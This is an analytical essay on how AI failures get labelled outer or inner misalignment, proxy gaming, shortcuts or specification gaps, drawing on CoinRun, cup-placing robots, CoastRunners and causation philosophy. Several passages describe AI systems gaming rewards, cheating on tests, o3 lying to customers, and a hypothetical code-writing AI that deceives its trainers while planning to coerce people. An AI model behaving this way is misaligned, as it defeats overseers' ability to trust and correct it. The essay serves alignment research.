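Krakovna and colleagues admit that they can't objectively separate gaming from welcome novelty, and that problem is most serious here. Their spectrum ranks unexpected solutions by how correct the specification was. Anyone can check the specification for Go against the game's rules, which are much older than the program. But for the sliding humanoid, the best evidence that the specification was correct or incorrect may be whether people are pleased with the slide. If so, we can't use the specification to decide whether they should be pleased.

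## Why the label depends on rewards that were never given

People who discuss AI safety often classify unwanted behaviour as either outer misalignment (the reward fails to capture what the designers want) or inner misalignment (the policy pursues something other than what the reward captures). The flipped brick is an outer failure, and the CoinRun agent's running past the coin is an inner one.

The categories have several names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Its example of misgeneralisation is the agent with the coin.

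Proxy gaming counts as outer misalignment and shortcuts usually count as inner, but sources disagree about specification gaps. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that misspecification is often due to underspecification, which implies that the gap is outer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralisation to an underspecified one, which implies that the gap is inner. If nobody decided where a cup should go when the tray moves, the two papers therefore suggest opposite categories for the robot's failure.

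### A quiz about pull requests

Rohin Shah, who proposed the term "goal misgeneralisation", later argued that sorting failures into outer and inner is often confused. He illustrated this with a quiz about an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers check each pull request and merge it if it is useful, and the system gets a reward for every merge. During training, the programmers always judge correctly. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

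In a longer version of the story, the system noticed during training that it was being trained, and it wrote useful pull requests to make the programmers trust it while it was already planning the farms.

Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers about both versions. A majority called the short version outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the long version inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent, because the long version is the short version with more information. If the extra fact makes the failure clearly inner misalignment, then the short version, which omits that fact, must be either inner misalignment or ambiguous.

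One of Shah's guesses is that people choose the label by how the failure is described. They call it outer if the description covers only the training process, and inner if it covers what the model was thinking. This habit predicts people's answers but can't be used to sort failures, because most failures involve both a training process that produced a bad model and a model whose thinking led to the bad result. People may also treat deliberate deception as the mark of inner misalignment.

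A more charitable explanation is that someone who thought deception unlikely in the short version may have said "outer" and meant "probably outer". Shah doubted this, expecting most researchers to find deception fairly likely there, although at least one reader reported having reasoned in roughly that way. The researchers also changed their minds quickly once they discussed the scenarios. The quiz is therefore evidence about the first reactions of a small group, and it does not show that a consistent scheme is impossible. The schemes that Shah goes on to examine are consistent, but each leaves something for the analyst to choose.

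### Choosing a reward for a case that never arose

One scheme compares the objectives found in the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour, a division that Shah and colleagues adopted in 2022. To apply it to the farms, we need to know how the blueprint scores a useless pull request that a captive has merged. Training never included one, so we need a counterfactual reward, the reward that would have been given if it had.

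Suppose each merge in training earned a reward of 1. If we say the reward was for usefulness, as a programmer would normally judge it, then the useless print statement earns 0. The system is doing badly by its own blueprint, so the failure is inner. If we say the reward was for getting a person to merge, then the print statement earns 1. The blueprint itself was wrong, so the failure is outer. Both descriptions fit every reward the system received, because in training people merged the useful pull requests and no others.

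Shah and colleagues had told a similar story in their 2022 paper, in which the system steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click "merge". They classed it as goal misgeneralisation because the intended goal was to implement the features people asked for. In that version, the reward came from a reward model trained on programmers' comparisons of pull requests. A third counterfactual reward is therefore the score this model would give the useless code, which anyone with the model could compute. That score might differ both from what an honest programmer would say and from what a bribed one would click.

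*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes another such system, which is rewarded according to how many of its pull requests the programmers deploy. Here the feedback is already faulty in training, because it rewards code with subtle problems that the reviewers miss. The paper lists both this faulty feedback and the model's own long-term goal of getting pull requests deployed as possible reasons for the failure. It warns that the two kinds of reason "may not be clearly separable".

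The difficulty also arises with real systems such as InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspected that its training had contained few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer to harmless questions" had earned the same rewards. That would make the failure goal misgeneralisation if the people rating the answers would have marked this one down. But they had been told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness and might have preferred it, in which case it is not goal misgeneralisation.

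Shah and colleagues asked one of InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that the raters would have disagreed, and the paper left the case undecided. Even if we knew how each rater would have responded, we might not have a single counterfactual reward unless someone also chose a way to combine the ratings.

### What counts as good feedback

In Shah's other scheme, the label depends only on the feedback that the system received in training, so nobody has to decide what a captive's merge would have been worth. The failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system still behaved badly later.

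But the scheme needs a definition of good feedback. If feedback is good when it rewards good outputs and doesn't reward bad ones, the failure is inner in both versions of the story, because the programmers approved only useful pull requests. If good feedback must reward only good outputs that the system chose for good reasons, the failure in the long version is outer, because the programmers rewarded useful code that the system wrote to deceive them. The short version becomes ambiguous because it doesn't give the system's reasons. Almost everyone in Shah's group had called the long version inner, which is right only if the definition considers outputs alone.

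*steve2152's shortform*, a series of forum posts, defends a distinction close to the one based on outputs, for rewards that depend only on external behaviour. Outer misalignment is when the AI did the wrong thing and was rewarded, and inner misalignment is when it did the right thing for the wrong reasons and was rewarded. It argues that if a reward is already given exactly when the behaviour is right, replacing it with a different reward for behaviour can only make matters worse. This applies to most of the robots discussed so far, because a program that checks the position of a cup, for example, has no access to why the arm put it there.

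An experiment with a language model shows that reasons can matter even when every rewarded output is good. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. The model could pass that test only by cheating, with code written specially for the test's input. When a prompt urged it to pass the tests at any cost, it cheated in 28% of its solutions. The researchers discarded those solutions and trained the model on the honest ones, with the urging removed from the prompt. The model then cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. Training on honest solutions without changing the prompt made it cheat less.

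The honest solutions came with written reasoning. Half of it mentioned the test cases, and in 32% of the examples the model stated an intention to pass the tests. The post's main explanation for the extra cheating is that training reinforced this attention to the tests along with the honest answers. The scheme classes the cheating as inner misalignment if the feedback is judged only by the model's outputs, because the feedback was then perfect, but as outer misalignment if the model's reasons count too, because some of the feedback was then bad.

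Human evaluators make mistakes, so the scheme also needs someone to decide how many mistaken rewards make the feedback bad. To tell whether the feedback was good, we may still need a counterfactual, though a smaller one: what the system would have received for a different action in the same situation. If the programmers would also have merged a pull request with a hidden security flaw, their feedback was less reliable than it appears from the record of merges. And if a robot keeps learning after deployment, someone has to decide when training counts as over.

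### Scoring the failure on the old reward

In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues give a test that seems not to depend on rewards that were never given. Unintended behaviour scores highly on the reward if the reward was misspecified, and poorly if the goal misgeneralised. A boat that circles for points instead of finishing its race scores highly, so its reward was misspecified. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin gets 0 instead of 10, so its goal misgeneralised.

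The post *Outer vs inner misalignment* uses the same idea to sort a policy's behavior in a new environment into four outcomes. The policy may be incompetent, or it may be competent and do what people want. If it is competent but does something undesirable, the failure is outer when the original reward function gives the behavior a high score and inner when the score is low. Without the word "undesirable", the division would count some good behavior as inner misalignment. For example, when the cup's tray has really moved to a new work area, the robot that follows the tray earns 0 by the painted rectangle but does what the designer wants.

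For the robot that always uses place A, the test finds a misspecified reward under the rectangle rule and a misgeneralised goal under the tray rule, even though both rules produced identical weights. Langosco and colleagues partly anticipate this when they write that a misspecified reward can produce failures similar to goal misgeneralisation if it is a proxy that works well in training and fails in new conditions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment on particular inputs. For the cup robot, examining the model can't establish which of the paper's two sources of misalignment is responsible.

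In effect, the footnote applies the scheme that compares objectives, and it needs a counterfactual reward for the same reason. *Outer vs inner misalignment* accepts this and says that the test makes sense if the new environment is fairly similar to the old one or the reward is fairly general, but that after a large change there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward.

Even in a small maze, it can be unclear how to extend the reward to situations not seen in training. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then found that it usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. If we extend the reward as "reach the line", the gem scores badly and the goal has misgeneralised. If we extend it as "reach the yellow thing", the gem scores well, and a designer who wanted lines would have to say that the reward was misspecified.

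Tampering with rewards causes a further problem. Suppose the cup robot dropped a cup on the floor and painted a new rectangle around it. The program might award 1 if it looked for paint, but would award 0 if it used the original coordinates. *Outer vs inner misalignment* puts tampering in a category of its own, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation.

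### Rewards with no influence

Shah complained that we often don't know counterfactual rewards. One reply was that we often do, since we can run the reward program, query the reward model or ask the raters. The more serious objection in that reply was that a reward that was never given had no influence on the policy, so it makes little sense to sort the policy's failures by what that reward would have been.

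Shah had already allowed an exception for simple cases such as CoinRun, where the reward is a program and people find it fairly clear, and agree, what reward the agent would have received in situations that never arose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* relies on this when it calls CoinRun's goal correctly specified because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. Having the reward written as a program answers the worry about vagueness, but not the worry that rewards never given had no influence on training. The program had a definite rule for coins in the middle of a level, but that rule never came into play during the original training. Shah accepted this objection as another good reason to be sceptical of the scheme.

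The objection seems right that the rectangle rule's reward for a cup on the bare table can't explain why the robot leaves cups there, since the tray rule would have led to the same behaviour. But rewards that were never given can still help predict what more training would do. If the two teams resumed training in the room with the moving tray, the rectangle rule would still give 1 for a cup at A, which would reinforce the robot's current behaviour. The tray rule would give 0 whenever the tray was elsewhere, so the learning algorithm would have an error to correct.

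The same disagreement underlies a dispute about the phrase "reward hacking". When OpenAI's model o3 lied and cheated while working for customers, many people called it reward hacking. steve2152 objected that a deployed model receives no reward, and that o3 might have learned to pursue results ruthlessly from training in which cheating never worked. One reply defended the wider usage, saying that people often apply the phrase to behaviour that scores well on some evaluation, especially if that type of evaluation could plausibly appear in training. Under this usage, the label can depend on a reward that the model never received and the developers never used.

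### Dividing the responsibility beforehand

Another proposal is to decide in advance what the reward function and the training process are each responsible for. In the example behind it, an AI system gains reward for correct answers and loses it for incorrect ones, so it kidnaps people and makes them ask it easy questions. One could blame the reward, because a penalty for kidnapping would have discouraged this. One could also say that the reward was correct for answering questions, and that training should have produced a system that stuck to that task. If the system was meant to look after human interests in general, a reward that ignored kidnapping would clearly be incomplete. For a narrow task, people disagree about how much the reward should cover.

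The two teams with the cup could agree before they start that the reward must be correct in every situation the robot could meet after deployment, and that the training process must produce a policy that does well by that reward. If the goal is to get the cup into the tray, the rectangle team's failure is then outer and the tray team's is inner. Or they could agree that the reward must be correct only in the situations that occur in training, and that any other cause of failure, including the choice of those situations, counts as a fault in the training process. Both rewards meet this standard because the tray was bolted down during training, so both failures are inner.

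A third division appears in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, which makes the training objective responsible for the environment as well as the reward. The argument starts from the best possible policy,

π* = argmax E[Σ rₜ]

which is the policy with the highest expected total reward, where the expectation is taken over the training distribution. If a badly behaved policy is optimal in this sense, then the objective and environment together favoured bad behaviour as much as good, and the failure is outer. If the policy isn't optimal, the training algorithm failed to find the best one. Suppose that the CoinRun agent did as well as possible in training, where the coin was always at the right-hand end. By this argument, its failure is outer, although its reward was for the coin and nothing else.

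Critics replied that training can never match deployment, so this definition would make practically every problem after deployment an outer one. Another participant, whose definition the post had borrowed, had meant the expectation to cover all data, including data from after deployment. On that reading, a CoinRun agent that misses coins isn't optimal, the reward was fine, and the failure isn't outer. Both sides used the same formula but disagreed about which situations the expectation E averages over. A later update to the post accepts the critics' definitions as reasonable but calls the names for them misleading.

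One commenter described an agent that must reach the exit of a maze, where every exit in training is a red door. The commenter classed a reward for touching red objects as an outer failure. A reward for reaching the exit, in the commenter's view, leaves a risk of inner failure, because the agent may learn to look for red. The commenter added that training generally can't produce an aligned policy in the outer case but could in the inner one. That doesn't follow if the exits are the only red objects in the training mazes, because the two rewards then always agree in training, as the two cup rules did.

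Agreeing on a division beforehand prevents anyone from picking one afterwards to shift the blame. Different people often write the rewards and collect the training data, and it helps them to know who has to check what. But a different agreement would have led to different labels for the same robot, as it did for the rectangle team.

### Five failures under the same criteria

The table applies the criteria to five failures from the earlier sections, with the cup robot listed once for each team's reward. A "yes" is evidence for outer misalignment and proxy gaming, and a "no" is evidence against them. The two questions about reward are the scoring and reinforcement criteria, and the questions about feedback use the two definitions of good feedback.

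| Failure | Would it score well on the training reward? | Did it earn reward in training? | Was the feedback bad, judged by outputs? | Was the feedback bad, judged by reasons too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm flips the brick | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hand hovers in front of the camera | Yes by the predictor or the clicks, no by a well-informed evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CoinRun agent passes the coin | No | No | No | Yes |
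| π0 picks the bag by the camera angle | No, if its loss counts as a reward | No | No | Yes |
| Cup left on the bare table, rectangle rule | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cup left on the bare table, tray rule | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the flipped brick gets the same answer throughout. The hovering hand comes close, with a single exception for the well-informed evaluator.

CoinRun and π0 count as inner under every criterion that looks only at behaviour. Their labels change when the criterion also considers the reasons for the behaviour, because in training the CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin by heading right, and π0 matched the demonstrations by relying on the camera angle. This criterion, shown in the last column, gives the same answer for all five failures, so it doesn't help to sort them. It would also be hard to use during training, since someone would have to discover that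 π0 was relying on the viewpoint before the two viewpoints were ever swapped.

The scoring and reinforcement criteria disagree only about the cup robot with the rectangle rule, so whether that case counts as "proxy gaming" depends on which criterion is used. The "shortcut" label is the same in both rows because it depends on a comparison between the moved tray and the bolted one, not on the reward. The "specification gap" label is also the same in both rows because neither team's rule closes the gap.

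## Several causes at once and the choice of what to repair

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo suggests asking what caused a failure instead of how a reward would have scored it. Once training ends, a policy no longer responds to rewards, so its behaviour in a new environment depends on the rewards it received earlier and on how it generalises from them. Inductive biases are the factors that influence this generalisation, such as a network design that makes shape easier to learn than position. Ngo proposes calling a failure outer misalignment if incorrect training rewards were its primary cause, and inner misalignment if inductive biases were.

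Ngo admits that rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a policy does, so deciding which is "primary" requires a measure. Ngo suggests asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few of them would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer. If strong inductive biases would have made it very hard to find rewards that worked, the failure is clearly inner.

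The arm that flipped the brick is an easy case, because measuring from the right point on the brick would have removed the reward for flipping. The cup robot is harder to fix. While the tray is bolted down, no reward for where the cup ends up can favour following the tray over always using A. By this test, the cup robot's failure is inner for both teams, whichever rule they used.

New technology could change that verdict. Rewards normally depend on behaviour, but Ngo mentions speculative proposals to make them depend on a network's internal activity too. A team might then be able to penalise the arm for ignoring the tray in its camera image, even though the tray never moved, and the failure would count as outer. Ngo accepts that what counts as an outer failure therefore depends on the technology available, and sees this as a benefit because outer failures are easier to recognise and fix.

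Rohin Shah thought looking for the root cause was an improvement for informal thinking, but objected that there is often no single root cause. Ngo's two candidates also don't obviously include the training environment. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced that agent's failure without changing the reward function or the learning algorithm.

### Conditions that work only together

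The boat that circled for points was in CoastRunners, a racing game that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward and assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

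The boat's circling required a reward for hitting targets, targets that reappeared, and a place to circle among them. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or the lagoon had not been there. They conclude that nobody can judge a reward function without looking at the whole environment.

They describe another case in which three conditions were needed. A developer named Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*, a long game in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before earning anything important. To encourage exploration, Whidden rewarded the agent for seeing new screens. The program stored small copies of past screens and paid a reward whenever the current screen s was far enough from all of them:

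min d(s, sᵢ) > ε

Here d measures the difference between two screens, the sᵢ are the stored screens, and ε is a threshold. With this reward, the agent soon left its starting room. It then stopped in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking. These kept combining into screens that differed from all the stored ones, so watching them gave more reward than travelling to the next town.

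Dharna and colleagues attribute the failure to a reward for novelty, an environment with random animation, and an agent that observed individual pixels. If any one of these had been absent, the agent would not have been stuck in front of the flowers. Whidden raised ε enough to stop the animations from earning repeated rewards, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. Another possible repair would have been to tell the agent only that flowers were present, without showing their exact shape and colour. Dharna and colleagues warn that an agent might then find another way to trigger novelty within those simpler observations.

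An agent's body can also contribute to a failure. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when their feet were off the ground. The reward for finding the hiders was reasonable, and a seeker that had to push against the floor could not have surfed.

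A policy's earlier training can be another necessary condition for a failure. OpenAI researchers trained a network to imitate videos of people playing *Minecraft*, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The reward program checked whether an item, such as a crafting table, had appeared in the player's inventory. If the agent closed the inventory at the right moment, a glitch made the item appear there without being crafted. The agent learned to collect rewards for these phantom items, which it could not use to make anything else.

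The failure did not occur with the same reward in the same game when the researchers started from a network that had imitated only the first few minutes of human play. They suspected that this network already had a stronger tendency to make basic tools properly. In Ngo's terms, a different inductive bias prevented the failure, and a reward program that recognised phantom items would presumably have prevented it too. It is hard to say whether the original network's inductive bias or the reward program was the primary cause.

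### Filing a failure by its repair

Dharna and colleagues had to choose between such causes when they sorted their 26 anecdotes into groups. One group contains agents that exploited a flawed objective, and another contains agents that exploited weaknesses in their environment. They assigned at least two cases to a group according to what was later repaired.

In one experiment with the video game *StarCraft II*, learning agents had to control small armies. Their rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight, but they had learned to run out of the "field of control", the area where the learned policies commanded the units. Outside that area, the game's own, fairly competent program took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary so that this program could no longer take over, and Dharna and colleagues therefore put the case under environmental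 weaknesses. They write that the same behaviour, with the same causes, would have gone under reward hacking if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for the takeover.

The other case comes from an early version of the hide-and-seek game, which had no outer boundary. The hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers put walls around the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it, so the repair could support either label. Dharna and colleagues put the case in the environment group but said it could easily have gone in the other.

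Dharna and colleagues do not apply the rule everywhere. OpenAI changed the environment by drawing thick lines in the scene to stop a simulated hand from hovering in front of the camera, but the case appears among the flawed objectives. That placement is defensible because the lines mattered only through their effect on the evaluators, whose judgments supplied the reward, and because a collection of anecdotes has to put each one somewhere. Dharna and colleagues describe their groups as overlapping and say that reward hacking can result from the objective interacting with the environment, the observations or the available actions.

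### Picking one cause

Philosophers have long argued about whether it makes sense to single out one cause. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) quotes John Stuart Mill, who held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that we have no right to call only one of them the cause, and David Lewis, who called singling one out "invidious discrimination". By this reasoning, the lagoon and the scoring rule were equally causes of the boat's circling.

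The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré took the habit more seriously. Dray (1986) explains in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts* that they thought people prefer abnormal conditions and fully voluntary human actions as causes. People call a hurricane the cause of the damage if it strikes where there has never been one, but where hurricanes are common, they blame the residents for not strengthening their houses. Lipton, in *Causation Outside the Law*, reports their claim that the line between causes and mere conditions is often a matter of fact, not legal policy. According to Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, recent psychological experiments support their principles about both abnormal conditions and voluntary actions.

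Dray points out that deciding what is abnormal involves value judgements. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a peasant blames a famine on drought, because the rain is usually sufficient. International food officials blame the government for not storing food, because droughts are common enough that governments ought to prepare for them. Both know there was a drought and the stores were empty. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) likewise lists several kinds of norm, including what usually happens, moral judgements and institutional policies, and says they may not always yield one correct account of what is normal.

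The philosopher R. G. Collingwood emphasised control. In one sense of the word, a cause is something we can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent something else. *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis*, a chapter by Dray, calls such a cause a "handle" and gives the example of an explosion. A chemist, a night-watchman and a City Hall investigator would name different causes for it, partly because each could take different steps to avoid another explosion. In *On the So-Called Idea of Causation*, a reprint of a paper from the 1930s, Collingwood (2014) recommends talking about means and ends instead when we use "cause" in this practical sense. For the *StarCraft* agents, we would then say that changing the boundary was a means of keeping them in the battle, without adding that the boundary caused them to leave.

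Hitchcock and Knobe connect abnormality with control. They asked people about a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, but one day both do. People rated whether each wire caused the short circuit on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), and the average was 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black wire. Nobody can seriously blame a wire, so the difference probably does not come from a wish to assign guilt.

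They explain that naming the abnormal factor directs attention to a good place to intervene. Moving the black wire would also have prevented the short circuit, but it might have disturbed something else, and the electrician would have needed to understand how the machine works. To put the red wire back, the electrician only needs to know the original design.

That advice is harder to follow when the part to repair depends on which norm is used, as in another case from Dharna and colleagues. An agent playing the dungeon game *NetHack* had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It reached an unprecedented 40% success rate by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed appearance at every step, and when one beside the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the reward program recorded a success. Earlier learning methods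 had not found this trick, so the unusual element was the new method, which used a language model's judgments of progress to guide exploration. But the part that was not working properly was the check for the Oracle, which had contained the fault all along.

### Three people look at the cup

Suppose a reward engineer, a data collector and a requirements author watch the robot with the rectangle rule put a cup on the bare table. The engineer notices that the rule never checks for a tray, and calls the failure proxy gaming. The data collector notices that every training run had the tray in the same place, and calls it a shortcut. The requirements author finds no sentence about what to do when the tray moves, and calls it a specification gap. They agree about what happened, but each names the failure after the part they can change.

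The engineer and the data collector might also blame each other's work. The engineer could say that the rule was normal for a bolted tray and that the training data were to blame. The data collector could reply that bolting things down is normal and that the rule was carelessly written. Hart and Honoré's preference for voluntary actions as causes might even lead someone to name the cleaner who pushed the tray aside, although the cleaner had no reason to think that this would affect a robot.

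The person whose part is blamed will probably be expected to do the repair. Hart and Honoré, however, distinguished causing harm from being responsible for it. Dray gives their example of a person in New York City who negligently starts a fire that spreads down a row of houses. The law there made that person liable only for the first neighbouring house, although the same negligence caused the fire to destroy the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* similarly separates which conditions were causally relevant from the grounds for limiting responsibility. A robot company could make the engineer responsible for checking every reward against moved trays, whether or not a better reward would have prevented this failure.

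### Whether the repair works

Even if the label depends on which repair people choose, it may not be entirely arbitrary. *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis* separates two tests for a cause. The inductive test is whether the effect would still have happened without the condition. The pragmatic test is whether there is a reason to single out that condition from the others that were also necessary. The interests of an engineer or a data collector affect the result of the pragmatic test but not the inductive one.

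To apply the inductive test to the cup, suppose the teams retrain from scratch with the tray sometimes at B, and the algorithm finds the policy with the highest expected reward. The table shows how many of 1,000 deployment runs would end with the cup in the tray if the tray were at A in 900 of the 1,000.

| | Tray bolted at A in training | Tray sometimes at B in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle rule | 900 | 900 |
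| Tray rule | 900 | 1,000 |

The team with the tray rule can repair its robot by moving the tray during training. The team with the rectangle rule must both move the tray and change its rule. If it only moved the tray, the rule would keep rewarding a cup at A. If it only changed the rule, the old and new rules would still give the same rewards, because the tray is bolted in place. The two robots have identical weights but need different repairs, whatever their failures are called. Calling the tray team's failure a shortcut correctly suggests that its reward needs no change. Calling the rectangle team's failure proxy gaming correctly suggests that new data will not be enough, but it could mislead readers into thinking that a new reward will be.

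For the rectangle team, neither the rule nor the bolts alone passes the inductive test, because fixing just one would not have prevented the failure. With the flower-watching agent, removing any one of the three conditions would have prevented it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) cites growing evidence that people name the abnormal cause when several are needed together, and the normal one when any of them would suffice. If that holds for engineers, they would tend to blame the rectangle robot's failure on whichever fault they considered more ordinary, perhaps the bolted tray. That would be a poor guide to the repair, because both faults need fixing.

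The requirements author's repair does nothing by itself, since writing "follow the tray" in a document does not change the reward or the data. But the other two need the written decision to know which rule and which runs to prepare. Another repair, which belongs to none of the three, is to use sensors that report only the gripper's position relative to the tray. The arm would then follow the tray under either rule, even with the bolts in place. This would be the wrong repair if the designer sometimes wants the cup left at A.

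The *StarCraft* case needs the same check. Dharna and colleagues say how they would have classified the failure if the researchers had used a penalty, but whether a penalty would have worked depends on its size. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a win is worth 1, the game's own program wins 90% of battles, and the learning agents win 30% when they fight for themselves. With a penalty of c for leaving the field, running away is worth 0.9 − c on average and fighting 0.3. The agents still do better by running away unless c is greater than 0.6, so a researcher who chose to repair the reward and set c at 0.5 would still have had the same failure.

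A repair can also stop one failure and leave room for another. After the hide-and-seek researchers enclosed the playing area, the hiders learned to push ramps through the walls to keep the seekers from using the ramps. The walls kept the agents from running away, as intended, but did not make the simulator's physics reliable.

Sometimes two repairs work equally well and the choice between labels is arbitrary. In the CoastRunners experiment, the designers could have changed the environment by stopping the targets from reappearing, or changed the reward by letting them reappear but rewarding each one only once. Either way, the boat would get no reward for a second lap of the lagoon. A programmer might reasonably choose the second repair because the reward file was already open, but that would be a poor reason to conclude that the reward had been the cause.

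## What experiments on the agent can establish

Whether a repair works depends on what the policy responds to, which is a property of the agent that experiments can test. For example, moving the tray distinguishes a cup robot that always uses place A from one that follows the tray. If a label such as "shortcut" describes something in the agent, experiments like this should be able to detect it.

### A wall the agent could walk through

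The CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin, might have been heading for the wall at the end, where the coin had always been, or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or turned back after passing through. This one reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time.

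Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the output that estimates how much reward is still to come. Their learning algorithm trains it together with the actor, which chooses the moves, and favours moves that turn out better than the critic estimated. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the agent kept going.

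So the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although the reward was for neither. That makes it hard to speak of "the agent's goal" as a single thing. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could go wrong this way even if its critic had learned the true value of every state.

The wall test is convincing because the two explanations predicted different movements and the result was the same every time. It doesn't rule out habits that weren't part of the comparison, such as moving away from the starting point. To call either habit wrong, we also have to know that the reward was for the coin, which the test didn't cover.

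### Agents and devices

To tell a wrong goal from a breakdown, Langosco and colleagues calculated whether a path through a 20-by-20 grid was better explained by an agent with a goal or by a device with a fixed rule.

For each possible goal, they calculated how likely a walker heading there, but sometimes moving at random, would be to take exactly that path. They averaged this over every rate of random movement from 0 to 1, and then over all the goals, giving each goal the same weight. The result is p_agt(τ), where τ is the path. They calculated p_dev(τ) in the same way for devices. A device here looks only at the square directly ahead, which may be empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and always makes the same move for the same kind of square. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that an agent produced the path is

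p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

In the table, a smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation of the path.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, walker reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, walker goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, walker wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
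| Goal moved, walker reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation distinguishes the walker that went to the goal's old location from the one that wandered. But the walker that found the moved goal also scores 0.9999, so the calculation detects purposeful movement regardless of the purpose. Only the other part of the definition, low reward in the new conditions, shows that the purpose is wrong.

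The figures also depend on the prior weights. The prior gives every accessible square equal weight, so the goal's old location is one of the candidates, and it explains the walk well. If the only candidate had been "the object, wherever it is", no goal would have explained a walk to an empty corner, and the calculation might well have favoured a device. The researchers generated the paths from rules, such as "take the shortest route to the old location", rather than from a trained network. The table is therefore a check on the formula, not evidence about how networks fail.

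Sometimes people can see what a policy depends on without running it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy written as a decision tree, a branching series of questions that a person can read. In the training world, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the policy had learned this layout and not the general task, and the agent got stuck in tests with other layouts. The work calls this goal misgeneralisation, but an agent that gets stuck would probably count as a device in the calculation above, so people can disagree about the label even when they can read the policy.

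### What different training leaves behind

The agent that followed its partner among the coloured spheres received its latest reward as an input. When Shah and colleagues swapped in the misleading partner, the agent could in principle have noticed the penalties, stopped following and tried other orders. Instead it kept following and did worse than an agent moving at random. When they turned its view upside down, by contrast, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. Neither a lack of information nor a loss of skill therefore explains the penalties it got for following the misleading partner. But the partner had always been right in training, so the agent had probably never had a chance to learn that a penalty could mean "stop following".

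In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues compared agents that differed only in how long their training runs lasted. An agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 for each collision with a monster. Shields earn nothing, but an agent that holds one destroys the next monster it meets. A good agent therefore focuses on shields while monsters are present and on apples once they are gone. Some agents trained on runs of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and others on runs of 100 or 200 steps. In tests lasting 200 steps, the agents trained on 25-step runs kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and gathered fewer apples. The agents trained on 100-step runs behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step runs.

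The reward rule was the same for all of them. Unlike the rules for the bolted tray, it also gave some evidence about the right goal during training, because apples earned points even in short runs and shields never did. Collecting shields regardless still scored well enough in runs of 25 steps for the habit to persist.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured what agents prefer in cases that the reward left open. They trained 108 agents in mazes, each to reach one object, such as a red cross, or one object and later another. They then offered every agent a choice between two objects, in 276 different pairings. For each agent they gave every object a score, and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

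1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the rest. The preferences were thus largely consistent, although training had never required these agents to choose between objects. The preferences also depended on training history, since agents trained on one object and then another were still drawn to features of the first. In a larger group of agents, a model that Brown and Young fitted only to agents with one stage of training could predict the preferences of agents with two.

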